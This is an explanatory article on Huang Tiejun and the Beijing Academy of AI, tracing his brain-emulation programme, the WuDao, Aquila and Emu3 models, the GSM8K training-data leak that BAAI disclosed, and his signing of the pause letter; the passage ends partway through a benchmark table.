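# Huang Tiejun and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence: from brain emulation to large models

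## Huang's argument for building a brain first, 2015–2019

Huang Tiejun, born in 1970, is a professor of computer science at Peking University. His laboratory biography, Peking University's *Tiejun Huang*, lists his research interests as visual information processing and brain-inspired intelligence. He also led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit research organisation founded in 2018. English sources translate his post there as director, president or dean. Wang Zhongyuan succeeded him in February 2024, according to LabIndex's *Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远)*, and Huang then became BAAI's chairman.

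Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a person can. Huang's definition has varied, and in the 2010s he tended to include self-awareness. He proposed to reach AGI through brain emulation, which means reproducing a brain's neurons (signalling cells), synapses (the junctions through which one neuron affects another) and wiring closely enough that the brain's functions reappear.

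BAAI became known for large models, which are neural networks with very many parameters (adjustable numbers), trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. Most are Transformers, a network design that relates every token in a sequence to the others. A token is a word, a piece of a word or some other small unit of data. Developers usually train large models by next-token prediction, or autoregression, in which the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Scaling means improving a model by increasing its parameters, data and computation. In a mixture of experts, each token passes through only a few of the model's sub-networks, so most parameters are unused at any step. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the trained parameters for others to download and run, under a licence that may set conditions. In the 2010s Huang argued for an approach much closer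 to biology, but he later came to see next-token prediction with Transformers as the path to AGI.

### From the "super brain" to imitationalism

In January 2015 Huang published an article in *China Reading Weekly* asking whether people could create a "super brain", a machine that matches or surpasses the human one. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on Huang and two other researchers, he saw no fundamental barrier to building one, whether engineers approximated the brain physically or in software. Once a machine matched the brain, he argued, it would have better components than living tissue and growing stores of data to learn from, and it could run without stopping, cooperate at any scale, and improve its own design. Huang hoped such a machine would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people are, but acknowledged that he might be too optimistic.

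Huang spent the next few years on the first half, which the second depends on. In *Research on multimedia technology 2015*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2016) summarised the programme in a slogan: imitate the brain in structure, approximate it in devices, surpass it in intelligence. They presented this "imitationism" alongside the established schools of AI, and conceded that brain-like computing was still a long way from industrial use.

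A year later Huang made the philosophical case on his own in *Imitating the Brain with Neurocomputer*, under the slightly longer name imitationalism. He began by asking whether a researcher who wants AGI should imitate intelligence or the brain. Most AI research, as he described it, starts from some principle of intelligence and then implements it. He accepted that order for particular abilities such as calculation, symbolic logic or playing Go, as DeepMind's AlphaGo does, but rejected it for AGI.

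His first premise is that function comes from structure. Huang, Yu and Liu (2019) develop his argument at greater length in their review *Brain-like Machine*. They distinguish the brain's structure, chiefly the neural network of the cortex, from its functions, intelligence and consciousness. They argue that a machine with the same structure should be trainable to the same functions, whether or not anyone can explain how those functions arise. They consider the structure, however large, a physical object of limited complexity, and they see no technical barrier to neuroscientists measuring it.

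The second premise is that explaining consciousness, which Huang and colleagues call an ultimate question for humanity, is harder than building a machine with human-like self-awareness, which they consider a major engineering challenge. They think it is backwards to make the engineering wait for the explanation, so the work should proceed from structure to function to understanding. They add that a working machine would speed up the study of the brain, presumably because engineers can inspect a machine far more easily than a living brain.

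Huang presented imitationalism as ordinary engineering, a method people had practised for thousands of years, and his main example was the first airplane. He was right that the machine came before the theory, since Wilbur and Orville Wright flew in 1903, fifteen years before Ludwig Prandtl's theory of the finite wing. But the Wrights are a poor example of copying. They left out feathers and flapping, added propellers, and in 1901 measured the lift of some 200 model wings in a home-made wind tunnel. By the time they flew, they had a good idea of which features of a bird mattered.

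The 2019 review gives a more recent example, deep learning (the training of many-layered artificial neural networks). Engineers know the structure of these networks and get good results from them, but still lack a theory of why they work. Huang and colleagues treat that theory as the next problem to solve rather than something needed before designing the network. The success of deep learning is evidence for building before explaining, but because these networks resemble a brain only loosely, it is also some evidence that a close copy of the brain isn't needed.

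### Mapping, devices and training

Huang wanted to build a neurocomputer, called a brain-like machine in the 2019 review, with artificial neurons and synapses built in hardware and wired like those of a biological brain. Building one takes three steps.

The first is to map the brain. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons of several hundred types, and about 10^14 synapses. The builder needs to know what each type of neuron and synapse does, and which neurons connect to which. Huang and colleagues were encouraged by the pace of imaging. In 2016 a US intelligence research agency began reverse-engineering a cubic millimetre of cortex, and a Japanese team announced a three-dimensional model of a fruit fly's neural network, with more than 100,000 neurons. In January 2019 *Science* reported that researchers had imaged a whole fly brain at nanometre scale in three days. The review's estimate for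 a detailed human map was about 20 years. (Huang gave other timescales for his hopes, including the "15-30 years" that the Future of Life Institute (2019), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, quotes.) A fly has roughly a millionth as many neurons as a person, and researchers must trace every fibre in an image of tissue to turn it into a wiring diagram.

The neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo (蒲, 2019) gave a more cautious estimate of what was known in *脑科学研究的三大发展方向* ("Three directions for brain science"). Poo thought that researchers understood quite well how single neurons encode and transmit signals, but knew very little about the whole brain's network structure and could not yet say what principles make neurons respond as they do in a given situation. Huang could accept all of this, since his plan tries to do without the principles, but the plan depends most on the network structure, which neuroscientists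 knew least about.

Next come the devices. Neuromorphic devices are electronic or optical components that behave like neurons and synapses, and what they have to reproduce is the spike. A neuron gathers input through its branches, or dendrites. The input changes the voltage across the cell's membrane, and if the voltage passes a threshold the neuron sends a pulse of about 100 millivolts, lasting one or two milliseconds, down its output fibre. A spiking neural network is a network whose units communicate by timed pulses of this kind. The simplest description of such a unit in the 2019 review is the integrate-and-fire model:

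$$\tau \frac{du(t)}{dt} = -\bigl(u(t) - u_{\text{rest}}\bigr) + R\,I(t)$$

Here $u$ is the membrane voltage, $u_{\text{rest}}$ the value it settles at without input, $I$ the incoming current, $R$ the membrane's resistance, and $\tau$ a time constant that sets how quickly the neuron responds. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards rest, and the second pushes it away. When $u$ passes a threshold $\theta$, the neuron fires and the voltage drops to a reset value below $\theta$.

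Suppose the neuron rests and resets at −70 millivolts, with a threshold of −50 millivolts and a time constant of 10 milliseconds. A steady input worth 15 millivolts ($RI = 15$) lifts the voltage towards −55, so the neuron never fires. An input worth 25 millivolts would lift it to −45, so the voltage crosses the threshold after 10 × ln(25/5), or about 16 milliseconds, and the neuron fires about 62 times a second. With an input worth 40 millivolts, it fires about 144 times a second. A small change in input can therefore switch the neuron from silence to steady firing, and the timing of the pulses carries information.

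The last step is to train the finished neurocomputer, which would perceive its surroundings through sensors, act through a physical body, and learn from what followed. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 building a machine that resembled a child's brain and then educating it. The synapses could learn by at least one rule known from biology, which Poo helped discover with Bi Guoqiang in 1998. Under this rule, the synapse from one neuron to another grows stronger if the first neuron repeatedly fires just before the second, and weaker if it repeatedly fires just after.

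Of the work covered in the 2019 review, the American biologist Gerald Edelman's comes closest to a trial of the whole method. From the 1980s, he built a series of "Darwin" machines based on anatomical and physiological data. The versions of 2005–2007 had about 50 simulated brain areas, 1.4 million synapses and 100,000 neurons, about as many neurons as a fly. Edelman's group used them to study how a rodent forms spatial memories as it runs a maze. Football robots from the same series won all five of their games against a Carnegie Mellon University team that used classical AI. Nobody had shown that the method would still work in a network a million times larger.

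### The case against ordinary computers

The case for new hardware is that conventional computers are poorly suited to simulating a brain. Almost all of them follow the design that John von Neumann set out in 1945, which keeps memory separate from the processor. A brain has no such division. Its neurons work in parallel, without a common clock, and each sends its pulses to thousands of others. Supercomputers are good at moving large blocks of data but bad at delivering huge numbers of tiny messages to thousands of destinations each. Huang and colleagues estimate that simulating a human brain in real time, even with simple integrate-and-fire neurons, would take about 100 machines the size of the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight. TaihuLight draws about 15 megawatts, so 100 such machines would draw about 1.5 gigawatts, the output of a large nuclear reactor.

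The reviewers objected to the artificial neural networks of the day on different grounds. These networks had no hardware of their own and depended on ordinary computers, and their units still followed a 1943 model that treats the neuron as an all-or-nothing switch. The standard biological description, the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, tracks how the membrane's voltage changes over time. The reviewers judged that deep learning handled timing only in a rudimentary way, and that stronger intelligence would need more complex and finely detailed networks. They offered the biological network as the most direct blueprint.

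Huang's hardware objections concern speed and power use. They don't rule out simulating a brain on an ordinary computer, and they weaken if hardware improves. To show that ordinary computers *cannot* reach AGI, Huang would need a barrier that better hardware could not remove, and in the 2019 review he and his colleagues try to identify one. A Turing machine, the mathematical model that defines what any ordinary computer can calculate, works on discrete symbols. Huang and colleagues say that it could never discover that 1 and the endless binary fraction 0.111… are equal, whereas people invented the concept of a limit and can see that they are. This is a poor example, because proof-checking software routinely handles limits by manipulating finite statements about them, as mathematicians do on paper.

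A better argument comes from the computer scientist Wolfgang Maass, who proved that a finite spiking network can imitate any Turing machine. The network stores a whole string of binary digits in the timing gap between two rhythmically firing units, with each further digit shifting the gap by half as much as the one before. Since a gap can take any real value, Maass argued that such networks can do more than a Turing machine. But long strings need extremely precise timing. If the rhythm repeats every 100 milliseconds and the pulses jitter by one millisecond, only about 100 gaps are distinguishable, which is enough for fewer than seven binary digits. According to the same review, random noise in neurons helps some kinds of computation, but it would spoil this kind of storage. Huang and his co-authors leave open whether a neurocomputer could exceed Turing's limit.

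### A brain's worth of TrueNorth chips

Dedicated hardware would need far less than 1.5 gigawatts. TrueNorth, a neuromorphic chip that IBM built with US defence funding, has a million integrate-and-fire neurons and 256 million synapses, and runs on 65 milliwatts. Matching the brain's 10^14 synapses would take about 390,000 of these chips, which together would draw around 25 kilowatts. That is roughly a thousand times what a living brain uses, but an ordinary office building could supply it.

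However, those 390,000 chips would contain 390 billion artificial neurons, about four times as many as a brain has, because each has only 256 synapses while a real neuron has thousands. A builder would have to combine several artificial neurons to represent each real one. The 25 kilowatts also excludes the links between chips, which would carry a great deal of traffic in a brain-sized machine. Every artificial neuron follows the same simple model, although the brain has several hundred types of neuron that behave differently. The calculation also leaves out which neurons should connect and how strongly, and there would be no reason to expect a machine with the right number of synapses, connected at random, to think.

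### How close a copy?

The first premise, that function comes from structure, holds only if the copy is faithful enough, and this is the weakest point in Huang's argument. One objection, carried by ArtsJournal, grants that the goal is to reproduce whatever makes the brain work. But the writer argues that to recognise those features, researchers must already understand the brain, "or at least have a theory the simulation can test", and that they have no such theory. If so, engineers would face the question Huang hoped to postpone, how the brain works, as soon as they began to design a neuron.

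The papers answer this objection only in its bluntest form. On Huang's account, engineers need to understand the brain's parts, and for single neurons much of that knowledge exists, as Poo agreed. Hodgkin and Huxley measured how a neuron's voltage changes and wrote equations that fit many types of cell, without any theory of thought. Huang argued that engineers could put enough well-measured parts together in the measured arrangement and train the result before they had a theory of the whole. This position is sturdier than the optimism mocked in a Scientific American blog post. *Artificial brains are imminent...not!* took aim at the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski's view that reverse-engineering the brain was becoming plausible. It caricatured his reasoning as the claim that machines will naturally soon mimic brains because knowledge is growing and computers are getting faster. Huang's 2015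 article relied on exponential trends in a somewhat similar way, but his 2017 argument mostly does not.

The reply doesn't settle which parts must be emulated. In 2017 Huang wrote of emulating neurons, synapses and "other essential neural components", but calling them essential presupposes an answer. Dendrites are a difficult case. The 2019 review credits the Chinese neuroscientist Zhang Xiangtong with discovering, in 1952, that dendrites are electrically excitable, so that synapses on them may finely adjust the timing of a neuron's firing. The integrate-and-fire model has one voltage for the entire cell and no dendrites, and nobody can tell from the wiring diagram whether that omission is harmless.

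Experiments had not settled the question either. In 2009 an IBM group simulated a network on the scale of a cat's cortex, with 8.61 trillion synapses and simplified neurons, but the review reports no cat-like behaviour. The same year Henry Markram's team in Switzerland chose detail over size and modelled a small piece of cortex from a two-week-old rat, with 10,000 neurons and tens of millions of connections. Their model produced gamma oscillations, a fast rhythm that the reviewers regard as unique to biological networks. This is real evidence for Huang's side, since a feature of living brains appeared in a copy of their structure, though producing a rhythm is still far from performing a task.

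Huang and colleagues expect brain-like function to appear once the precision of the simulation "reaches a certain range", but they give no figure for it. If a neurocomputer failed to learn, its builder could therefore always blame a lack of detail rather than the premise.

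## WuDao and Aquila: the large models BAAI built and released, 2021–2023

BAAI, which Huang led, turned to large models while his neurocomputer was still a proposal. In May 2020 the American company OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. In March 2021 BAAI unveiled WuDao 1.0, a family of four Chinese models. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua University professor and BAAI's vice-president for academic work, led the project. According to Synced, an AI news site, more than 100 scientists from several Beijing institutions took part.

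The models were small compared with GPT-3. Wen Yuan handled Chinese and English text with 2.6 billion parameters. Wen Lan, with 1 billion, learned to match pictures to text from 50 million image-text pairs. Wen Hui, with 11.3 billion, could write poetry and answer questions. Its developers trained it by hiding stretches of text and having it predict the missing tokens in order. Wen Su applied a Google language-model design to proteins and genes.

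BAAI claimed that Wen Yuan did about as well as GPT-3 on 20 Chinese language tasks. The result is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI had trained GPT-3 overwhelmingly on English. Synced also lists studying "brain-inspired language models" among the project's aims. This aim recalls Huang's imitationalism, but Wen Yuan was an ordinary Transformer, with no spiking neurons or wiring copied from a brain.

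WuDao 2.0 followed on 1 June 2021, with 1.75 trillion parameters. Tang called it "the largest in the world", according to AI Business' *Chinese AI academics claim to have created the world's largest language model* (2021). The previous record-holder, Google's Switch Transformer, had 1.6 trillion parameters, but most coverage compared WuDao 2.0 with GPT-3, which had a tenth as many. WuDao 2.0 worked with text and images, and Analytics India Magazine put its training data at 4.9 terabytes, of which 1.2 terabytes were Chinese and English text.

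### How a mixture of experts works

WuDao 2.0 and the Switch Transformer both reached their size by using a mixture of experts, whereas GPT-3 is a dense Transformer. Each layer of a dense Transformer mixes information between tokens and then passes every token through the same feed-forward network, which holds most of the layer's parameters. A mixture of experts replaces that network with many feed-forward networks (the experts) and a small gating network that determines which of them each token goes to.

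For a token represented by a list of numbers $x$, a typical gate multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix $W$ and turns the results into positive scores that add up to 1. The system keeps only the few experts with the highest scores, runs the token through those, and adds up their outputs, weighted by score:

$$g = \text{softmax}(Wx), \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

Here $E_i$ is expert $i$, $g_i$ is its score, and $T$ is the set of experts kept. Suppose there are four experts, with scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the system keeps two. The output is then 0.5 times the first expert's result plus 0.3 times the second's, and the other two are not run on that token. Developers can therefore add experts, and so parameters, with little change in the computation per token. *HetuMoE* (2022), a paper on training such models, describes this as the main attraction of the design.

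The difficulty is mostly in the engineering. Without correction, the gate tends to send most tokens to a few experts, so developers add rules that balance the load. The experts also need far more memory than one chip has, so tokens have to travel between machines to reach them. *FastMoE* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) describes the software that Tang's team used, which spreads the experts over many graphics processors (GPUs) so that the number of experts can grow in proportion to the number of chips. Google's version needed Google's own chips, but FastMoE worked with PyTorch, a standard open-source toolkit. *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* (Du, 2021) reported that FastMoE let BAAI train WuDao on Chinese supercomputers as well as on ordinary GPUs.

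### What 1.75 trillion parameters amounted to

A year later Tang's group at Tsinghua explained how it had arrived at the figure. According to Tsinghua University's *GLM-130B*, the team started from a dense model of 4.8 billion parameters and expanded it to 480 experts. That is enough for a rough calculation. Let $s$ be the parameters that every token uses and $e$ the size of one expert, both in billions:

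$$s + e = 4.8, \qquad s + 480e = 1750$$

This gives $e \approx 3.64$ and $s \approx 1.16$. The computation for one token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters it passes through. The results below are illustrative, since they assume all experts are the same size and each token uses a fixed number of them.

| Experts used per token | Parameters used per token | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
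| 1 | 4.8 billion | 3% |
| 2 | 8.4 billion | 5% |
| 48 | 176 billion | about equal |
| 480 | 1.75 trillion | ten times |

Models of this kind usually send each token through one or two experts. If WuDao 2.0 did the same, GPT-3 used about 20 to 36 times as much computation per token. WuDao would have needed ten times GPT-3's computation only if every token had gone through all 480 experts, which the design was meant to avoid.

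The idle parameters can still be useful, since different experts can store different things. But Tang's group wrote in 2022 that mixture-of-experts models do less well than dense models of the same size. The group described building a dense model of over 100 billion parameters as an entirely new challenge, and found it much harder than expected. Training that model, GLM-130B, took two months on 96 servers with eight GPUs each. It scored 44.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and university subjects, 0.9 points above GPT-3. If the 1.75-trillion-parameter model had been far more capable than GPT-3, it is hard to see why the group would have put so much effort into a model a thirteenth of its size.

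Outsiders also had doubts. On the day of the launch, Du warned that the numbers "don't tell a full story". *DeepSpeed-MoE* (2022), a Microsoft paper published seven months later, described FastMoE as research software and noted that results from large-scale training with it were "not available yet".

BAAI announced results for WuDao 2.0, but many of them came from smaller models under the same name. BAAI claimed to beat OpenAI's CLIP and Google's ALIGN at matching English captions to pictures, and OpenAI's DALL-E at generating pictures from text. The image generator was CogView, a Transformer of about 4 billion parameters that produces a picture token by token. CogView's results are evidence that Tang's team could build good models, but they don't show how well WuDao 2.0's other 1.7 trillion parameters performed.

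BAAI was also more open with its tools than with its largest model. It published the FastMoE code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, along with some of the Wen Yuan models. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* mentions several of these models, from a series that included one with 198 billion parameters. The team released 5 million of the 650 million image-text pairs it had collected, according to *WuDaoMM* (2022). BAAI planned a platform through which customers would send requests to the models themselves, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-3.

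### Huang, Tang and Zhang Hongjiang at the launch

The strongest claims about AGI at the launch came from Zhang Hongjiang, then BAAI's chairman. Du quotes him as saying that "the way to artificial general intelligence is big models and big computer". *全球最大智能模型“悟道2.0”在京发布* ("World's largest intelligent model, WuDao 2.0, released in Beijing"; Hua, 2021) reports a milder version, in which he calls large models plus large computing power *a* feasible path to AGI. He compared such models to power stations, saying they turn data into intelligence for everyone else to use. Tang's stated goal was a machine that could think like a person and go beyond the Turing test, by learning from structured knowledge as well as raw data.

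Huang gave a more commercial reason for BAAI's concentration on large models, saying that only "the biggest, best performing few" would end up in industrial use. In June 2021 he was running one of the world's most conspicuous scaling projects, but he had not adopted his chairman's view of where scaling led. By Du's account, he did not think large models alone would produce AGI. WuDao was BAAI's model for information, and Huang said BAAI was also building Tiandao for physics and Tianyan for the life sciences, the field in which it pursued its brain simulations. He hoped eventually to fuse the three.

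He made the practical case at more length that October, in an interview with *Science and Technology Daily*. Until then, he said, developers had trained a separate small model for each application. Each one needed labelled data and a lot of manual adjustment, and smaller firms couldn't afford the specialists. A large model could handle many tasks with little or no further training, so those firms could use one that already existed. He also thought that the theory of how deep learning works was still too immature for uses that demand high reliability, and called for basic research into the models' inner workings. In 2017 he had been content to build a machine before explaining how it worked, but here he was concerned with whether people could rely on one in use.

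### Aquila

BAAI's next language models were far smaller. In June 2023 it released Aquila-7B, with 7 billion parameters, and a chat version. BAAI acknowledged that the design drew on GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA models, but it trained the model from scratch. About 40% of the training text was Chinese, according to BAAI's *AquilaSQL 7B*, the documentation for one of the model's variants. BAAI's *Aquila 7B* described a 33-billion-parameter model as "coming soon". On 12 October BAAI released the Aquila2 series, whose main model had 34 billion parameters. An experimental model with 70 billion followed in November.

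These models were dense, so their smaller size did not necessarily mean less computation. Aquila2-34B uses all 34 billion parameters on every token, which takes four to seven times the computation per token estimated above for WuDao 2.0.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aquila2 Technical Report*, describe how BAAI trained the series by next-token prediction. The main novelty was a system for changing the mixture of data during training. The developers tracked the model's errors, its test scores and how fast its parameters were changing, and adjusted the mixture when progress slowed. For Aquila2-34B they divided the training into three phases:

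- In the first phase, the model learned general language from 523 billion tokens, mostly of web text, including text that BAAI had collected for WuDao.
- The second phase used 1,053 billion tokens, with a growing share of textbooks, academic papers and other material dense in knowledge.
- In the last phase, of 298 billion tokens, the developers rewrote some of this material as questions and answers and added datasets for specific tasks.

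The 34-billion-parameter model ran on 512 GPUs, each processing about 666 tokens a second. At that rate, processing 1.87 trillion tokens takes about 64 days.

Aquila2-34B averaged 72.2 over 20 tests in Chinese and English. (The text of the technical report gives 68.09, but the 20 scores in its table average 72.2, so the lower number is probably left over from an earlier draft.) On the 18 tests that also had scores for Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, Aquila2-34B averaged 72.7 and Llama 2 averaged 68.0. Aquila2-34B's lead was largest in Chinese. Llama 2 scored higher on most of the English tests of everyday reasoning.

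Some of that lead probably comes from preparation for the tests. The last phase of training included academic datasets with question formats much like those of the benchmarks. On OCNLI, a Chinese test of whether one sentence follows from another, the 34- and 70-billion-parameter models scored about 80, and none of the rival models scored above 63. BAAI also included test questions in the training data by mistake. A dataset of more than two million maths samples, recommended by one of its regular partners, contained all 1,319 test questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. BAAI explained the leak in *AquilaChat2-34B*, its public notes on the chat model, where it also withdrew the GSM8K scores and said that it had searched all its training data for questions from 21 other tests.

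The 70-billion-parameter model did worse than the 34-billion one, averaging 66.5. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to a limited budget, which covered only 1.27 trillion tokens and so left the model with too little text in the early phases to cope with a sharp change of data in the last. BAAI's rivals surpassed all of these scores long ago.

### What BAAI gives away, and why

Aquila's terms were much more permissive than WuDao's. BAAI published the code under Apache 2.0 and the weights under its own Aquila licence, which permits commercial use with some restrictions. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has not approved the Aquila licence, so "open weights" is more accurate than "open source". The European Open Source AI Index's *AquilaChat* (2026), which assesses the 70-billion-parameter chat model, credits BAAI with releasing the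 weights and training code and describing the pretraining data thoroughly, but faults it for not disclosing which instructions it used to train the chat version.

The Aquila2 weights were still available in 2026. BAAI has continued to publish open weights since Aquila, including those for its BGE text-search models and the multimodal model Emu3.

Lin Yonghua, BAAI's vice-president and chief engineer, gave the fullest explanation of that policy in a public lecture in June 2023. Li (2023) reports in *林咏华：打造基座大模型等同于AI中的CPU，以开源、评测推动产业落地* ("Lin Yonghua: building base models is like building the CPU of AI") that she compared products like ChatGPT to the tip of an iceberg, with base models, datasets, testing tools and software for different chips underneath. Lin said that BAAI's mission was to build all of these underlying parts and release them in a form that businesses could use.

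Huang's own reasons concern BAAI's role more than open weights as such. In a 2025 interview summarised in Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025), he said that BAAI should be "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do". Open models fit that description well, since few universities could run 512 GPUs for two months and few companies want to give away what they have paid to train. When Tang's group planned GLM-130B, it could not at first find a sponsor for such a large model that would be given away. Huang's 2021 argument about small firms also favours open models, since a firm that can't train a model gains most from one it can download and adapt.

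### The pause letter

In March 2023, less than three months before BAAI released Aquila, Huang signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* lists Huang among the signatories. Pranksters added some false names in the first days, as the institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), but Huang's signature was very likely genuine, because he was still crediting the letter with real influence two years later.

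A minority of Chinese respondents to an online survey that April shared his position. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), by the Chinese research centres CLAI and CAIEG, found that 27% of 566 respondents supported the pause and another 6% wanted a broader one covering all large models. About 31% opposed the pause, and 30% thought that a pause wouldn't work. Among respondents who worked on large models, 46% were opposed.

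BAAI's releases did not break the terms of the letter Huang had signed. A six-month pause would have lasted until late September, so Aquila-7B came out in the middle of it and Aquila2 a few weeks after the end, but neither was anywhere near the letter's threshold, GPT-4. BAAI claimed only that its best chat model was close to GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, or somewhat above it. On MMLU, Aquila2-34B scored 73.7 and GPT-4 had scored 86.4. The gap in computation was much wider. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training Aquila2-34B took about 4 × 10^23 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, some fifty times as many. The letter also stated that it did not ask for "a pause on AI development in general".

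It also means that BAAI gave up very little by signing. A pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI and perhaps a few other American companies while everyone behind them caught up. The letter's criticism of a "dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models" is harder to reconcile with WuDao 2.0, whose launch focused on size. Lin's promise to release everything could also have conflicted with the letter if BAAI had reached GPT-4's level, because the signatories wanted regulators to track highly capable systems, and nobody can recall weights once others have downloaded them.

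Huang did take the risks seriously in public. According to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*, BAAI's conference of 9–11 June 2023 gave them particular attention, and its speakers included Max Tegmark, whose institute had organised the letter. In a mid-2025 interview, Huang claimed that the letter was why OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5, which is implausible because OpenAI had released several major models in the meantime. He also argued for building stronger shields rather than blunting the spear for fear that it was too sharp. He didn't renounce the pause, but this is a different remedy from a pause, and it would require safety research, of which BAAI has not been a major producer.

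## How Huang came to favour next-token prediction

Huang's own work on safety shows what kind of AGI he expected while BAAI was building WuDao. In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), Liu, Zhang and five colleagues, including Huang, called the neurocomputer one of the basic routes to AGI. They kept the 2019 review's timescale of about 20 years for analysing the brain in detail, and expected the results to guide the design of future neural networks.

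Liu and colleagues wanted AGI to hold human values of its own, because no list of rules can cover every situation. They suggested that evolutionary algorithms or reinforcement learning (training by reward) might instil these values. People got their values through mechanisms that evolved over many thousands of years. The paper argues that these mechanisms suit the human nervous system and so could carry over only to an emulation of a whole brain. This isn't much help as safety advice, since a faithful copy of a person would have human vices too. The paper also counts the neurocomputer's opacity as a danger. If a brain-like machine diagnosed patients, doctors could judge its reliability only from statistics, which is a drawback of building a machine before anyone can explain it.

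### Brain research alongside the large models

BAAI was also trying out brain emulation on a tiny roundworm, *C. elegans*. At its 2022 conference it presented MetaWorm, a simulated worm that could smell and move, with 106 neurons modelled in detail. According to Technology Times (2022), Huang said it was the most precise model of its kind.

Its successor, BAAIWorm, covers all 302 of the worm's neurons. Lei Ma, a former vice-director of BAAI's life simulation centre, published it with his team in *Nature Computational Science* in December 2024. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* explains that each simulated neuron has separate segments for its dendrites, cell body and output fibre, so its voltage can vary from one part to another, unlike in cruder models that give each neuron a single voltage. The network drives 96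 muscles in a soft body that swims through a simulated fluid. As the worm moves, the concentration of food around it changes, which alters the activity of its neurons and so its next movement. The simulated worm moves much as a real one does, and its movements changed when the team disturbed the connections between neurons.

This is good evidence for Huang's premise that function comes from structure. But Ma's team could not take the whole structure from neuroscientists' complete map of the worm's connections. They had to adjust the strengths and delays of the connections until the simulated neurons behaved like recorded ones. A human brain has roughly 300 million times as many neurons as the worm, and nobody has a complete map of one. BAAIWorm, BAAI's closest approach to brain emulation, is also software and did not need the special hardware that Huang had once thought important.

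Liu, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *From small brains to smart machines*, would rather extract the principles behind the worm's nervous system than reproduce it neuron by neuron. Their method merges neurons with similar roles, shrinking the network from 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections to 122 nodes and about 2,400 connections while preserving its key properties. If that is right, a close copy contains a lot of detail that a machine doesn't need.

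BAAI worked on large models and brain emulation in parallel in these years. In 2021 Huang thought that large models alone would not produce AGI. *Brain-inspired artificial intelligence research* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2024), a review he co-wrote, proposes eight directions for research towards general AI, without ranking them. These include large models that balance structure and function, models of particular brain structures, and embodied intelligence, in which a machine learns by perceiving and acting through a body.

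The review criticises existing AI much more strongly than Huang would two years later. It says most systems do "fitting" rather than "cognition", and recommends a full study of the brain, after which "we may know what intelligence should be provided to machines". Huang had rejected this order of work in 2017, but he was one of eleven authors, so the recommendation may not reflect his own opinion. His laboratory at Peking University hadn't dropped the subject, and was still called the "Brain-inspired Lab" in May 2025.

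### How Emu3 works

By then BAAI had built Emu3, the model that Huang now uses as his main evidence. Xinhua's *Chinese developer launches multimodal model unifying video, image, text* (2024) reported its release that October. Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI's director, said the model had validated next-token prediction as a powerful method beyond language. Wang Xinlong led the project, and Huang was one of three senior leads.

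At the time, next-token prediction was the dominant method for language models, but not for images or video. The best image and video generators were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Systems that answered questions about pictures usually attached a separate image-reading network to a language model. The preprint *Emu3* (2024) describes an attempt to do all of this with one Transformer.

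The first step is to turn everything into tokens. A separate network, the tokenizer, divides a picture of 512 × 512 pixels into a grid of 64 × 64 cells and gives each cell one of 32,768 codes, so the picture becomes 4,096 tokens. Each code takes 15 bits, so the whole grid takes about 7.7 kilobytes, roughly a hundredth of the size of the uncompressed picture. The tokenizer also compresses video over time, fitting four frames into 4,096 tokens.

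Next, the developers put text and visual tokens into one sequence, with markers for the start of a picture, the end of each row and the end of each frame. If the caption comes before the picture, the Transformer learns to draw what the words describe. If the caption comes after it, the Transformer learns to describe what is there. In both cases training reduces the same quantity:

$$L = -\sum_t w_t \,\ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

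Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $p$ is the probability the model gave it, and $w_t$ is a weight of 1 for text tokens and 0.5 for visual tokens. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one in four, the loss is 1.39 for a text token and 0.69 for a visual one. Visual tokens have a lower weight because there are so many of them that they would otherwise dominate the training.

Emu3 makes a picture by generating one token after another, and the tokenizer turns the finished grid back into pixels. It makes video the same way, but video takes many more tokens. Emu3 can process 131,072 tokens at once, enough for 128 frames at this resolution, or a little over five seconds at 24 frames a second. It can continue a video past that point by predicting new frames from the latest ones.

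The Transformer itself is fairly ordinary. It has 8 billion parameters and follows the design of Meta's Llama 2, with a larger vocabulary to hold the visual codes. BAAI trained it from scratch, using the same text as for Aquila.

Robot actions can also be represented as tokens. *Nature* published a paper on Emu3 in early 2026, and Huang discussed it in an interview with the Chinese outlet The Intellectual, published in English by Geopolitechs as *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*. He said that the team had converted Emu3 into a model that handles vision, language and action, and that this model matched specialised robotics models on CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot must complete several tasks in a row.

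### How good Emu3 was

The 2024 preprint compares Emu3 with specialised models in three areas. Higher scores are better on all of these tests.

| Test | Emu3 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval (pictures that match a description) | 0.66 | SDXL 0.55; DALL-E 3 0.67; Stable Diffusion 3 0.74 |
| Average of 12 tests of understanding pictures | 62.1 | LLaVA-1.6 61.7 |
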